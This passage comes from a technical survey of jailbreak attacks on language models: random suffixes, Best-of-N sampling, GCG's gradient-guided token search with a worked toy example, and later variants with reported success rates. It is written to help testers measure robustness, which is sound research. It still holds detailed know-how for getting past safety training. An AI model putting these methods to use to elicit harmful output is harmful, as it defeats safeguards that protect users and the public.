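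On models with safety training, the largest increase in success rate from these alterations was between 11 and 21 points, depending on the model. Editing single characters worked better than inserting strings, sometimes by a factor of two or more. Vega and colleagues suggest that edits change how the tokenizer splits the request more than insertions do, so the model can still understand the text, but it looks unlike the examples in its safety training. On Llama-3-8B with a system prompt that encouraged safe answers, the success rate was 9.1% with no alteration. Adding random suffixes raised it by 3.3 points, and deleting characters raised it by 10.7.

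Larger models tended to be safer, with exceptions. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2 was 23 points safer on average than the 0.5-billion version, but the 7-billion version improved on the smallest by less than that. The largest Phi 3 was less safe than the smallest. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, had mixed effects. Eight-bit versions stayed within five points of the originals, but most four-bit versions were noticeably less safe, and Llama 3 lost about ten points. Qwen 2 7B appeared to become safer at four bits, but this may only mean that its answers had become worse.

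The judge was a language model trained for this set of requests. Vega and colleagues checked it by having people read 1,220 batches of 25 answers. When a batch contained nothing harmful, the judge still reported a success 12.5% of the time for requests with random suffixes, compared with 2.4% for unaltered requests. These errors matter most when the measured gain is small. In November 2024, GPT-4o complied with 34.9% of the unaltered requests, and random suffixes added 3.8 points. If the judge's error rates were the same for GPT-4o as for the whole sample, false positives could have added about six points. The 9.3 points added by deleting characters are harder to explain this way.

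The comparison also gives the altered requests 25 tries and the unaltered requests only one. When Vega and colleagues let the models sample their answers and gave the unaltered requests 25 tries as well, the random alterations usually lowered the success rate, although deleting characters still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Much of the apparent benefit of the other alterations came from the extra tries.

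### How small chances add up

If every try at a request has the same chance p of working, and the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a random suffix has a 5% chance of making the soup company's chatbot reveal the recipe. With 25 fresh suffixes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. If the chance were 0.1% per suffix, 25 tries would succeed only 2.5% of the time, but 10,000 tries would succeed almost always. A low success rate per try therefore gives little protection against someone who can automate the attack.

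Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this formula on data from repeated attacks on models of 2024 and earlier. It described individual requests well, but applying it to the average success rate does not describe a whole test set, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose the average is 5%, but half the requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none. After 25 tries, the attack will have broken about 46% of the requests, while the formula gives 72%. If instead one request in 20 always works and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% however often the attacker tries. Differences between requests always make the true rate lower than the one calculated from the average, so that calculation gives an upper limit.

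Tries on the same request can also depend on one another. Say that one random suffix in ten makes the chatbot reveal the recipe half the time, and the others never work. The average chance is again 5%, and the attacker again collects 25 answers:

| How the attacker spends 25 tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 25 suffixes, one answer each | 72% |
| 5 suffixes, five answers each | 40% |
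| 1 suffix, 25 answers | 10% |

If the model always picks the most probable token, asking again with the same suffix adds almost nothing. For this reason, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models new alterations and repeated answers separately. A paper that reports "25 tries" should specify which of the two it counted. Tries are also not independent if a service blocks an account after several suspicious requests.

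### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) extends the same idea to thousands of attempts. The method randomly scrambles letters, changes their capitalisation and alters characters, while keeping each request readable. It repeats this until an answer is harmful or it has made 10,000 attempts. It uses no gradients, and earlier attempts don't guide later ones. Although it adds no suffix, it shows what unguided variation can achieve over many attempts.

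The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench and had people review every answer that the automated judge flagged. An answer counted as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information. After 10,000 tries, the attack had succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 100 tries, the rates were 50% and 41%, and the 100-try attack on GPT-4o cost $9. A single plain request worked on Claude 0.6% of the time.

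As a control for repeated sampling, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times and compared the results with those from 500 altered versions. On the strongest text models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the alterations raised the success rate by a factor of 3.5 to 22. This seems to conflict with Vega and colleagues, who found that most alterations did not help once the model sampled its answers. However, the two experiments used different models, and Hughes and colleagues combined several kinds of alteration and made 20 times as many tries. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy.

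Prompts that had worked once often failed when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15%. A prompt picked from thousands because it succeeded therefore looks stronger than it is, and a tester should run it again before quoting its success rate. Requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model also tended to be hard on others, so a second model is not a fully independent test.

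Allowing more tries can change which attack looks best. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared random alterations with ADV-LLM, an optimised attack, on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM did better with one try, but random alterations were ahead by the fifteenth. A comparison of a filler suffix with an optimised one should therefore report success rates for several different numbers of tries.

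Testers would like to predict the success rate at 10,000 tries without making that many. Hughes and colleagues found that success rates followed a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate falls by a constant factor each time the number of tries doubles. Schaeffer and colleagues explain how this can happen even though the failure rate on each request falls much faster. The easy requests succeed early, and a few very hard ones then slow the rise in the average. Feng and colleagues estimate the rate by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

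Biroli disputes that there is a fixed power law. In tests of small open models from 2024, the failure rate fell at an increasing pace as N grew. Using data from the first 100 tries, a statistical model that allowed for this predicted the share of unbroken requests at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2. The method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. But most of these tests relied on an unreliable judge. When a person checked a sample from one model without seeing the labels, only 14% of the answers the judge had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. Biroli's predictions held up when repeated with the HarmBench labels, so the shape of the curve is better supported than the failure rates themselves.

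### Who can use filler, and on which models

These changes require different kinds of access.

| Change | Where it goes | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Added space | After the whole template | Someone running an open model, or an operator by mistake |
| End markers | End of the user's message | Someone running an open model, or a user of a service that lets the markers through |
| Random suffix or character edits | User's message | Any user |

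Adding the space requires control of the template, which ordinary users lack. Someone who tampers with a template in a shared software library would have that control, and interfaces that allow prefilling give customers similar control. End markers are easier to block. Yu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT's web interface removed its own marker, and the markers of some closed models are not public. A test that feeds these tokens directly to an open model can therefore overstate the danger to users of a hosted service.

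Most of the evidence concerns models from 2023 and 2024. The newest model in these experiments on random character changes is GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025. The evidence for 2026 models is indirect, but it shows that unguided trial and error still worked on some leading ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a random search that combined known jailbreak techniques instead of random characters. The search found many combinations that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

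*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that prompts that try to persuade the model succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. If attempts on the same request were independent, 25 attempts would succeed at least once on at most about 10% of requests on Fable 5 and 86% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion may work quite differently from random characters, so random suffixes need their own test. Sending each of 100 requests 25 times with a fresh random suffix and 25 times without one, as a control, would require only 5,000 answers.

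## Searching for a suffix with gradients

GCG keeps a single suffix and improves it one token at a time, using the model's gradients to find changes likely to help, so it needs white-box access. This is more efficient than sending random strings, because a failed random string does nothing to improve the next one. The search starts from a placeholder, usually a row of exclamation marks, and runs for a fixed number of steps.

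### The target and the loss

The search works by lowering a number, but no simple formula measures whether a model has answered a request. A complete harmful answer could serve as the target text, but Zou and colleagues point out that a request has many acceptable answers, and the model may be more likely to give a different one. The search could instead let the model write freely and score its answer with a classifier. Carlini and colleagues explain that this would take a lot of computation, because the software would have to generate the answer one token at a time and then trace the gradient back through every step.

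Both groups therefore target only the start of the answer. GCG uses the longer kind of target prefix described earlier, "Sure, here is the soup recipe", which repeats the request so that a suffix that changes the subject cannot easily reach a low loss.

The loss is again the negative log probability of this target prefix. Because the prefix is fixed, the software can place it after the prompt and compute the probabilities of all its tokens in one forward pass. The search can change only the suffix tokens.

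### Why ordinary gradient descent fails on tokens

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, moves every adjustable number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It works well on images because a pixel's brightness can change by tiny amounts. Carlini and colleagues used it to alter the pictures given to three open systems that accept images and text. Within 500 steps, they could make all three produce a chosen toxic text every time.

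Tokens are discrete, so a program cannot change one by a tiny amount. But the model converts each token into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, and the rest of its calculation is smooth, so a program can run gradient descent on the embeddings instead. Zou and colleagues found that attacking a model this way is fairly easy. However, the resulting embeddings, known as a soft prompt, usually don't correspond to real tokens, and public chat services accept only text. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that replacing each part of a soft prompt with the nearest real token makes it much worse. Doing this after every step can also stall the search, because after a small change the nearest token may still be the original one.

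Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to avoid stalling. It keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens and uses it to update the copy. Small moves can then add up until a different token becomes the nearest. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which adjusts the probability of each token at each position and then draws strings at random from those probabilities. Some of these strings can fail even when the search has reached a low loss, so Guo and colleagues draw several. GBDA cut one news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, but both GBDA and PEZ did very poorly on chat models.

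GCG belongs to a line of methods that began with HotFlip. These methods work with real tokens throughout the search and use the gradient only to estimate which token swaps would help.

### One step of GCG

Software can represent a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token itself is one and all the others are zero. Multiplying this vector by the model's table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. The multiplication also works with fractions, so the software can compute how the loss would respond to mixing in a little of another token. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose their character swaps this way in HotFlip, and GCG does the same with tokens:

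1. Run the model forward and backward once. This gives a gradient entry for every vocabulary token at every suffix position.
2. At each position, make a shortlist of the k tokens with the most negative entries.
3. Draw a batch of B swaps at random. Each swap replaces the token at one position with a token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on each of the B altered suffixes and compute its true loss.
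5. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest loss and go back to the first step.

The gradient gives an estimate of what each swap would do:

estimated change in loss = entry of the new token − entry of the current token

The current token's entry is the same for every swap at a given position, so it doesn't affect the shortlist. The final choice depends only on the true losses, not the estimates, so *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction that takes less compute and keeps the exact evaluation.

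As published, GCG replaces the current suffix with the best altered one in the batch, even if every swap raises the loss. This may help the search escape a local minimum, but testers should save the best suffix found so far. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes a version of AutoPrompt, GCG's predecessor, that accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss.

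### A worked example

Suppose the soup company's chatbot is a toy model with a vocabulary of six tokens, and each embedding is a single number:

| Token | ! | cup | tree | moon | sock | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −1 | −3 |

The suffix has three tokens with embeddings a, b and c. The target is "Sure, here is the soup recipe", and its loss is

loss = 0.9 + 0.5(a − 2)² + 0.5(b + 1)² + 0.1(c − 4)²

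The starting suffix is "! ! !", so a, b and c are all 0 and the loss is 5.0. The chatbot would begin its reply with the target about 0.7% of the time, since e^−5 ≈ 0.007.

At this starting point, the slope of the loss is −2 for a, 1 for b and −0.8 for c. A token's gradient entry is the slope at its position multiplied by its embedding. For "moon" in the first position, this is −2 × 5 = −10. The entry for "!" is always 0, so here each entry is also the estimated change in loss. With k = 2, the shortlists contain six swaps:

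| Position | New token | Estimated change | True change | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moon | −10.0 | +2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | tree | −4.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | lamp | −3.0 | +1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | sock | −1.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | moon | −4.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | tree | −1.6 | −1.2 | 3.8 |

GCG has to run the model to get the values in the last two columns. Suppose B = 4, and the random draw picks both swaps at position 1, plus "sock" at position 2 and "moon" at position 3. Their true losses are 7.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 3.5. GCG keeps "tree ! !", which has the lowest loss and raises the probability of the target to about 5%.

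A method that relied on the gradient alone, without computing the exact loss, would have put "moon" in the first position and raised the loss to 7.5. The estimated drop of 10 is impossible because it would make the loss negative, and a negative log probability can't be below zero. The slope correctly shows that *a* should increase, but the best value is 2 and "moon" overshoots it by 3.

Two more steps could lead to "tree sock moon", the best of the 216 possible suffixes, with a loss of 1.0 and a probability of 37%. Improving one token at a time works well here because each position has its own term in the formula. In a real model, changing one token alters the effect of the others, so the gradient has to be recomputed after each swap and the search can get stuck.

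### How accurate the gradient is

The error with "moon" also occurs in real models. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, since revised) attributes it to terms that the estimate leaves out, which can become large when two embeddings are far apart. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes the same problem geometrically. A token can score well because it lies in the right direction or merely because it is far away.

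Li and colleagues measured the size of the error with a one-token suffix. At every tenth step out of 100, they compared the gradient's ranking of its top 64 tokens with their ranking by true loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. Penalising distant tokens raised it to 0.285, which is still weak. These figures measure only the order within the top 64, which as a group could still be much better than a random selection from the vocabulary.

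Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found some evidence for this when they used the same estimate to search for prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B. When they drew swaps from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens at a position, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the largest improvements came mostly from near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, swaps that the gradient favoured were more likely to help. The gradient was therefore useful for narrowing the vocabulary but unreliable for picking the best swap. GCG uses it only for narrowing, although the gradient's accuracy may differ on jailbreak targets.

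### The size of the search

Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size used by Llama 2, this gives the following numbers:

| What is counted | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suffixes | 32,000^20 | about 10^90 |
| Single-token swaps at each step | 20 × 32,000 | 640,000 |
| Swaps on the shortlists | 20 × 256 | 5,120 |
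| Swaps evaluated at each step | B | 512 |
| Swaps evaluated in 500 steps | 500 × 512 | 256,000 |

One forward and one backward pass estimate the effects of all 640,000 swaps, so nearly all the computation goes into the 512 exact evaluations. Li and colleagues took 49 minutes to complete such a run against the 7B version of Llama 2 on a single graphics card. Evaluating every possible swap exactly would take 1,250 times as many forward passes, or about six weeks for one request.

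Cutting the batch from 512 to 64 reduced the time to 7 minutes and the success rate from 65.5% to 58.2%. The extra evaluations in the larger batch therefore helped, but with strongly diminishing returns. GCG also keeps no record of the suffixes it has tried, so it wastes some evaluations on repeats, about 6% of them in five test runs.

### Why searching every position helps

These methods differ in how they use the gradient. HotFlip makes the swap that the gradient estimates to be best, without checking any others. AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, picks one position, shortlists k tokens for it and computes the exact loss for each. GCG shortlists tokens for every position and evaluates a batch of swaps drawn from all the shortlists. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change but found that it had a surprisingly large effect, even with the same number of evaluations per step.

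The toy model suggests one reason. If AutoPrompt picked position 2, the lowest loss it could reach would be 4.5, because no token there helps much. With four evaluations at a randomly chosen position, it would reach an average loss of 3.67. GCG would average 3.19 by drawing four different swaps from the six in the table. This advantage is modest at a single step, but it can build up over the hundreds of steps in a real search.

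In practice, some positions are also more useful to change than others. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) examined 1,000 steps of GCG and found that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose gradient entry was positive. This fits the formula for the estimated change, since a high entry for the current token makes every replacement look better. AutoPrompt can use a whole step on a position where the current token is already good.

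A single position may also have too few good candidates. With k = 256, AutoPrompt has at most 256 different swaps to choose from at each step, so it cannot fill a batch of 512 without repeats, whereas GCG has 5,120. Zou and colleagues did not test separately how much each of these factors contributes.

### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the first 100 entries from each half of AdvBench. In one test, the model had to reproduce a harmful string exactly. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and the 20 adversarial tokens made up the whole user message. In the other test, the model had to follow a harmful instruction, and the adversarial tokens followed the instruction as a suffix. Any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success, and a person sometimes had to judge whether a response qualified.

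All four methods could change 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps. GCG and AutoPrompt had the same k and batch size. PEZ and GBDA each optimized 16 strings at once from random starting points, and only the best of the 16 results counted.

| Method | Vicuna, exact strings | Vicuna, instructions | Llama 2, exact strings | Llama 2, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
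| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The exact strings give the clearest comparison between GCG and AutoPrompt, because no judge is needed to tell whether the output matches. GCG's lead there is far too large to be chance. On instructions, the two methods were almost equal on Vicuna, which is very easy to break. GCG's 11-point lead on Llama 2 could be partly luck, since the test used only 100 requests, but its lead on that model was much wider when a single suffix had to work on many requests.

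The exact-string test is also harder because many different answers can count as following an instruction. A search that doesn't reach its target string may therefore still get the instruction followed. This probably explains why AutoPrompt made Vicuna follow 95% of the instructions but reproduce only 25% of the strings.

Li and colleagues report more recent results on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. They used a smaller search, with batches of 64 and k = 32. For each request, they tested the ten suffixes with the lowest loss and kept the best score. Two model judges graded each answer between 0 and 1, so the success rate is an average grade.

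| Model | Average final loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.981 | 47.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.485 | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.312 | 77.9% |

Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, was easier to break than Llama 2, released in July 2023. Later safety training did not make these small open models reliably resistant to a search published in 2023. The table includes no large models. A white-box search on those takes more compute and is often impossible because the weights are secret.

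The losses do not predict the success rates well. GCG reached a lower loss on Llama 2 than on Gemma but succeeded less often. Models differ in what they write after the target prefix and in how often they comply after a different opening.

### What a failed run shows

When GCG fails to find a working suffix, the model may be robust or the search may be too weak. On Llama 2, separate searches for each request succeeded on only 56 of 100, yet one suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 others. The two sets of 100 requests were different but similar, so working suffixes probably existed for many of the 44 requests on which GCG failed. In tests by Li and colleagues, a later variant called I-GCG had a success rate of 89.6% on Llama 2, compared with 58.2% for GCG with the same number of evaluations.

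Stopping the search too early is a common cause of failure. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for only 20 steps, with batches of 256. It succeeded on 75.0% of requests, as judged by a refusal-phrase rule, compared with 99% in the 500-step experiment by Zou and colleagues. The two studies used different judges and requests, so the gap only roughly indicates how much a longer run helps.

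The results also depend on chance, because each batch is random and an early swap can lead the search into a dead end. In their feature searches, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt, and the gap between the best and worst runs was typically a fifth of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting prompts written by a language model did better than ones made of random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A tester who runs GCG once per request may therefore record a failure that another random seed or starting suffix would have avoided.

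Mistakes in setting up an attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. The missing blank token in Llama 2's target, described earlier, lowered GCG's success rate by 28 points. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's tokenizer did not handle a row of exclamation marks properly, so they started the search from ten copies of "Sure!" instead.

GCG's results are particularly hard to interpret on models that reason before they answer. When Li and colleagues switched on Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning mode, GCG's success rate fell from 77.9% to 30.5%. Their target in this mode required the model to end its reasoning before writing "Sure, here". The average final loss rose from 0.312 to 0.733, so the search was worse at making the target likely. Reasoning may have made the model safer, but part of the drop could come from the harder target. The same doubt applies to the 4.0% success rate that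 Tan and colleagues measured for GCG on GPT-OSS-20B.

Testers can learn more from a failed attack by reporting the final loss along with the success rate. If the loss is high, the search did not reach its target, and a stronger one might. If the loss is low but the model still refuses, the target was a poor stand-in for compliance, and a different target may work better.

They can also check the search on problems known to have a solution, such as the GPT-2 puzzles described earlier. Carlini and colleagues built these by putting up to a million token sequences in front of each of a set of ordinary texts and recording the rare outputs. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama", but a few contexts lead to something else, such as a closing bracket if the name follows an opening one. An attack had to find a sequence that produced the same rare output. GBDA, the weaker of the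 two methods they tested, solved only 3.1% of the puzzles.

Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack should pass tests like these before anyone relies on it to measure robustness. A simpler check for GCG is to run the same code with the same budget on Vicuna-7B, where it should succeed on nearly every request. If it doesn't, the tester should fix the search before drawing conclusions about a new model.

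## Strengthening the search

A GCG attack can fail because the search was too weak, so a test of robustness needs the strongest search the tester can run. Since 2023, researchers have changed the search's objective, the changes it tries at each step and where it puts the tokens. Some have also replaced the gradients with random changes, or with a language model trained to write suffixes.

### What the search aims for

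A model can begin with the usual target prefix, "Sure, here is" followed by the request, and still not give a harmful answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG with this target on 50 harmful requests against four open chat models and labelled 800 answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 usually started to comply and then gave an incomplete or unrealistic answer. Suffixes that reached a lower loss caused fewer refusals but more empty answers, so over 80% of them still failed. Writing the target prefix into the answer, which brings the loss to zero, hardly helped.

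The wording of the target also matters. Llama 3 tends to open with "Here" instead of "Sure", and removing "Sure" from the target gave lower losses and more successes.

Zhu and colleagues therefore choose target prefixes separately for each model and request. Models without safety training write many candidate prefixes. The researchers put each one at the start of the tested model's answer, let the model finish the answer 25 times and have a judge count the harmful results. They also compute how likely the model is to write that prefix before any search. Longer prefixes usually lead to more harmful answers but are harder to elicit, so the final score balances the two.

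A search can aim at several openings at once by adding their probabilities. Suppose two openings would lead the soup company's chatbot to give the recipe, and their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.03. The combined loss is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and the search can lower it by making either opening more likely.

The table gives success rates for GCG with the usual target and with a single chosen one.

| Model | Usual target, 20 tokens | Chosen target, 20 tokens | Usual target, 40 tokens | Chosen target, 40 tokens |
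|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 24.0% | 26.1% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 54.6% | 16.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 45.0% | 16.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 42.0% | 9.5% | 51.0% |

Searching over the entire 40-token prompt instead of only a suffix raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80%. With the usual target, doubling the suffix length barely helped on the three newer models, which is consistent with the target itself being the problem. The same strict judge chose the new targets and scored the results, which could favour those targets, but three other judges also found clear improvements.

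Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, made a simpler change. They added a phrase to the target in which the model describes its own output as harmful. On 50 requests to Llama 2, this raised GCG's success rate from 54% to 82% but lengthened the average search from 510 to 955 steps.

Other methods score the whole answer. REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning, samples several answers, has a judge grade them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Claudini* (2026), which compares 33 earlier attack methods, describes a version of GCG that uses the HarmBench classifier as the judge. Choosing swaps this way takes about four times as many forward passes as choosing them with the usual loss. With white-box access, a search can also target the internal signals that lead a model to refuse.

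Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tested how much the score matters when the rest of the search stays the same. Their method appends no suffix. It rewords the request by replacing, deleting or reordering words, or by adding a short phrase that asks for more detail. The tested model answers each version in full, and a small language model called HarmSig grades the answer from 0 to 1. The ten best versions go on to the next round. The researchers ran this search on 100 requests to Llama 2 with four different scores:

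| Score that guided the search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random number | 1% |
| Share of the request's words that appear in the answer | 2% |
| Probability of the usual target prefix | 8% |
| HarmSig's grade for the whole answer | 59% |

The HarmBench classifier judged the results, so HarmSig was not used to evaluate itself. In a separate check of 200 answers from two other models, the classifier labelled 71.0% as harmful, and two human readers labelled 70.5% and 72.5% as harmful.

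This is good evidence for scoring whole answers in a search that rewords requests, but the method would be hard to apply to GCG. ECHO needs at most 1,000 answers per request, while a full GCG run would need 256,000. ECHO's best reported success rate is 89%, on Qwen2.5-7B, where a request counts as a success if any of 25 saved prompts worked. The single best prompt worked on 72% of requests. Prompts developed on an open model worked on only 10% of requests to GPT-5.4, even with 25 tries.

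### Which changes the search tries

GCG often finds several good swaps in one step but uses only the best. The method of Jia and colleagues, called I-GCG, ranks the swaps by their true loss and combines the top seven one at a time. It then computes the loss of each combination and keeps the best. In the earlier worked example, GCG tested four swaps on the suffix "! ! !". Combining them in order of loss gives:

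| Swaps combined | Suffix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best one | tree ! ! | 3.0 |
| Best two | tree ! moon | 1.5 |
| Best three | tree sock moon | 1.0 |
| All four | moon sock moon | 5.5 |

One step now reaches the best possible suffix, whereas GCG would need at least three. The last swap makes the suffix worse because it replaces "tree" with "moon" in the first position. Swaps can also interfere with each other in a real model, so the search has to check every combination. These checks add only seven evaluations to GCG's usual 512.

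On Llama 2, this change alone raised the success rate from 54% to 72% and cut the average search from 510 steps to 418. The gain is nine requests out of 50, so luck may account for part of it. Jia and colleagues also tried starting each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. This raised the success rate less, to 68%, but cut the average search to 64 steps. With both changes and the new target, I-GCG succeeded on all 50 requests in an average of 55 steps. A fair comparison should also include the work of finding the starting suffix.

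Momentum makes the search less sensitive to a single misleading gradient. Instead of the latest gradient g, the search uses a running average m:

new m = μ × old m + (1 − μ) × g

With μ = 0.4, the old average has a weight of 40%. Updating the average takes almost no compute, but the benefit can be small. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, Zhang and Wei's momentum method succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama 2, one request more than GCG.

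ADC, a later continuous method that *Claudini* also describes, works much better than PEZ and GBDA. It keeps a mixture of tokens at each position and improves it by gradient descent. Each mixture can contain about 2^w tokens, where w is a running average of how many target tokens the model gets wrong. This limit is about eight tokens when w is 3 and falls to one when w is 0. ADC therefore moves gradually from mixtures to real tokens. At every step, it also tests the suffix made of the most heavily weighted token at each position.

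Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, split a search's 500 steps across several runs instead of using them all in one. They start with ten runs of 30 steps, then continue the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each. They choose suffixes by the number of training requests with a low loss, the average loss over all requests, and the average loss on the hardest half, so that a suffix doesn't win just by doing extremely well on easy requests.

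Xiao and colleagues optimised each suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200 others. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. It reached 65.2% when they used the new selection rule only for the final choice, so the way the search chooses suffixes matters as well as the number of runs. However, they put the optimised tokens before the request and told the model how to begin its answer, so the result may not hold for an ordinary suffix. The work also needs independent replication, because the standard deviations are placeholders, according to a note under one of the paper's tables.

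### Where the tokens go

GCG can optimise tokens at the start of a message as easily as at the end. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tried both positions on five open models with 100 AdvBench requests, using GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
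| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position is always better. Only the gap on Mistral is far too large to be chance, but the 15-point gap on Qwen is probably real too. Testing Qwen only with suffixes would have underestimated the risk.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tried the optimised tokens at the other end of the message and counted a success if either position worked. For tokens optimised at the start, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. Testing both positions also gave the attack a second attempt, so a fair control would run GCG twice in the same position.

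### Searching without gradients

The simplest alternative to gradients is random search, which changes a few tokens at random and keeps the change if the target becomes more likely. It needs next-token probabilities but not the model's weights. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* used this method to raise the probability of the first target token. It also used a long handwritten prompt and starting suffixes adapted to each model, so its results do not measure the effect of random search alone.

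In the worked example, swaps chosen without a gradient are less likely to help. Six of the 15 possible single-token swaps from "! ! !" lower the loss, so a random swap helps 40% of the time, compared with 67% for a swap from GCG's shortlists. With 32,000 tokens to choose from instead of six, helpful swaps may be much rarer, which would make the shortlists more valuable.

Another approach is to train a language model to write suffixes. Training takes a lot of computation, but writing a suffix for each new request then takes little. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) used a version of Llama 2 as the generator. For each training request, the generator proposes 48 possible next tokens at a time, and a search keeps those that make the target more likely. The generator then learns to imitate the best suffixes, and its proposals improve as the cycle repeats. The search also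 favours ordinary language, so the suffixes are readable. Against Vicuna-7B, their average perplexity was 12, compared with over 90,000 for GCG's.

Training took about 16 hours on two graphics cards for a 7B model. The generator then wrote a suffix in one or two seconds, while GCG and similar methods needed at least 20 minutes per suffix, so training saves time overall after about 50 requests. On new requests to Vicuna-7B, the generator succeeded 33.4% of the time with one suffix and 87.5% with ten. On Llama 2, the rates were only 1.0% and 7.7%, but they rose to 12.5% and 46.1% when the generator first learned from suffixes found on another model. These rates come from a rule that checks responses for refusal phrases, and some of the successes were harmless answers because the suffix had changed the meaning of the request. A stricter judge lowered the rates by roughly 10 to 15%.

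AmpleGCG learns from suffixes that GCG has found. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, it succeeded on 66% of requests to Vicuna and 28% to Llama 2. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) needs even less access because it uses only the text of the answers. Its generator first learns from suffixes written by a model without safety training. The method then represents each new suffix as a list of numbers and fits a statistical model that predicts how harmful the resulting answer will be. It sends the tested model only the suffixes whose predicted score is high or uncertain. A language model grades the answers on 21 criteria, and the generator is trained to favour the suffixes that scored well.

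| Method | Access to the tested model | Work for each new request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, I-GCG, momentum, ADC | Weights and gradients | A new search |
| Random search | Next-token probabilities | A new search |
| ECHO | Text of answers | Up to 1,000 answers |
| AdvPrompter | Next-token probabilities during training | Seconds |
| AmpleGCG | Weights and gradients to collect suffixes | Generating suffixes |
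| GASP | Text of answers | Generating suffixes |

A universal suffix also avoids the cost of a new search, but it cannot adapt to each request as a generator can.

### Letting AI agents design the search

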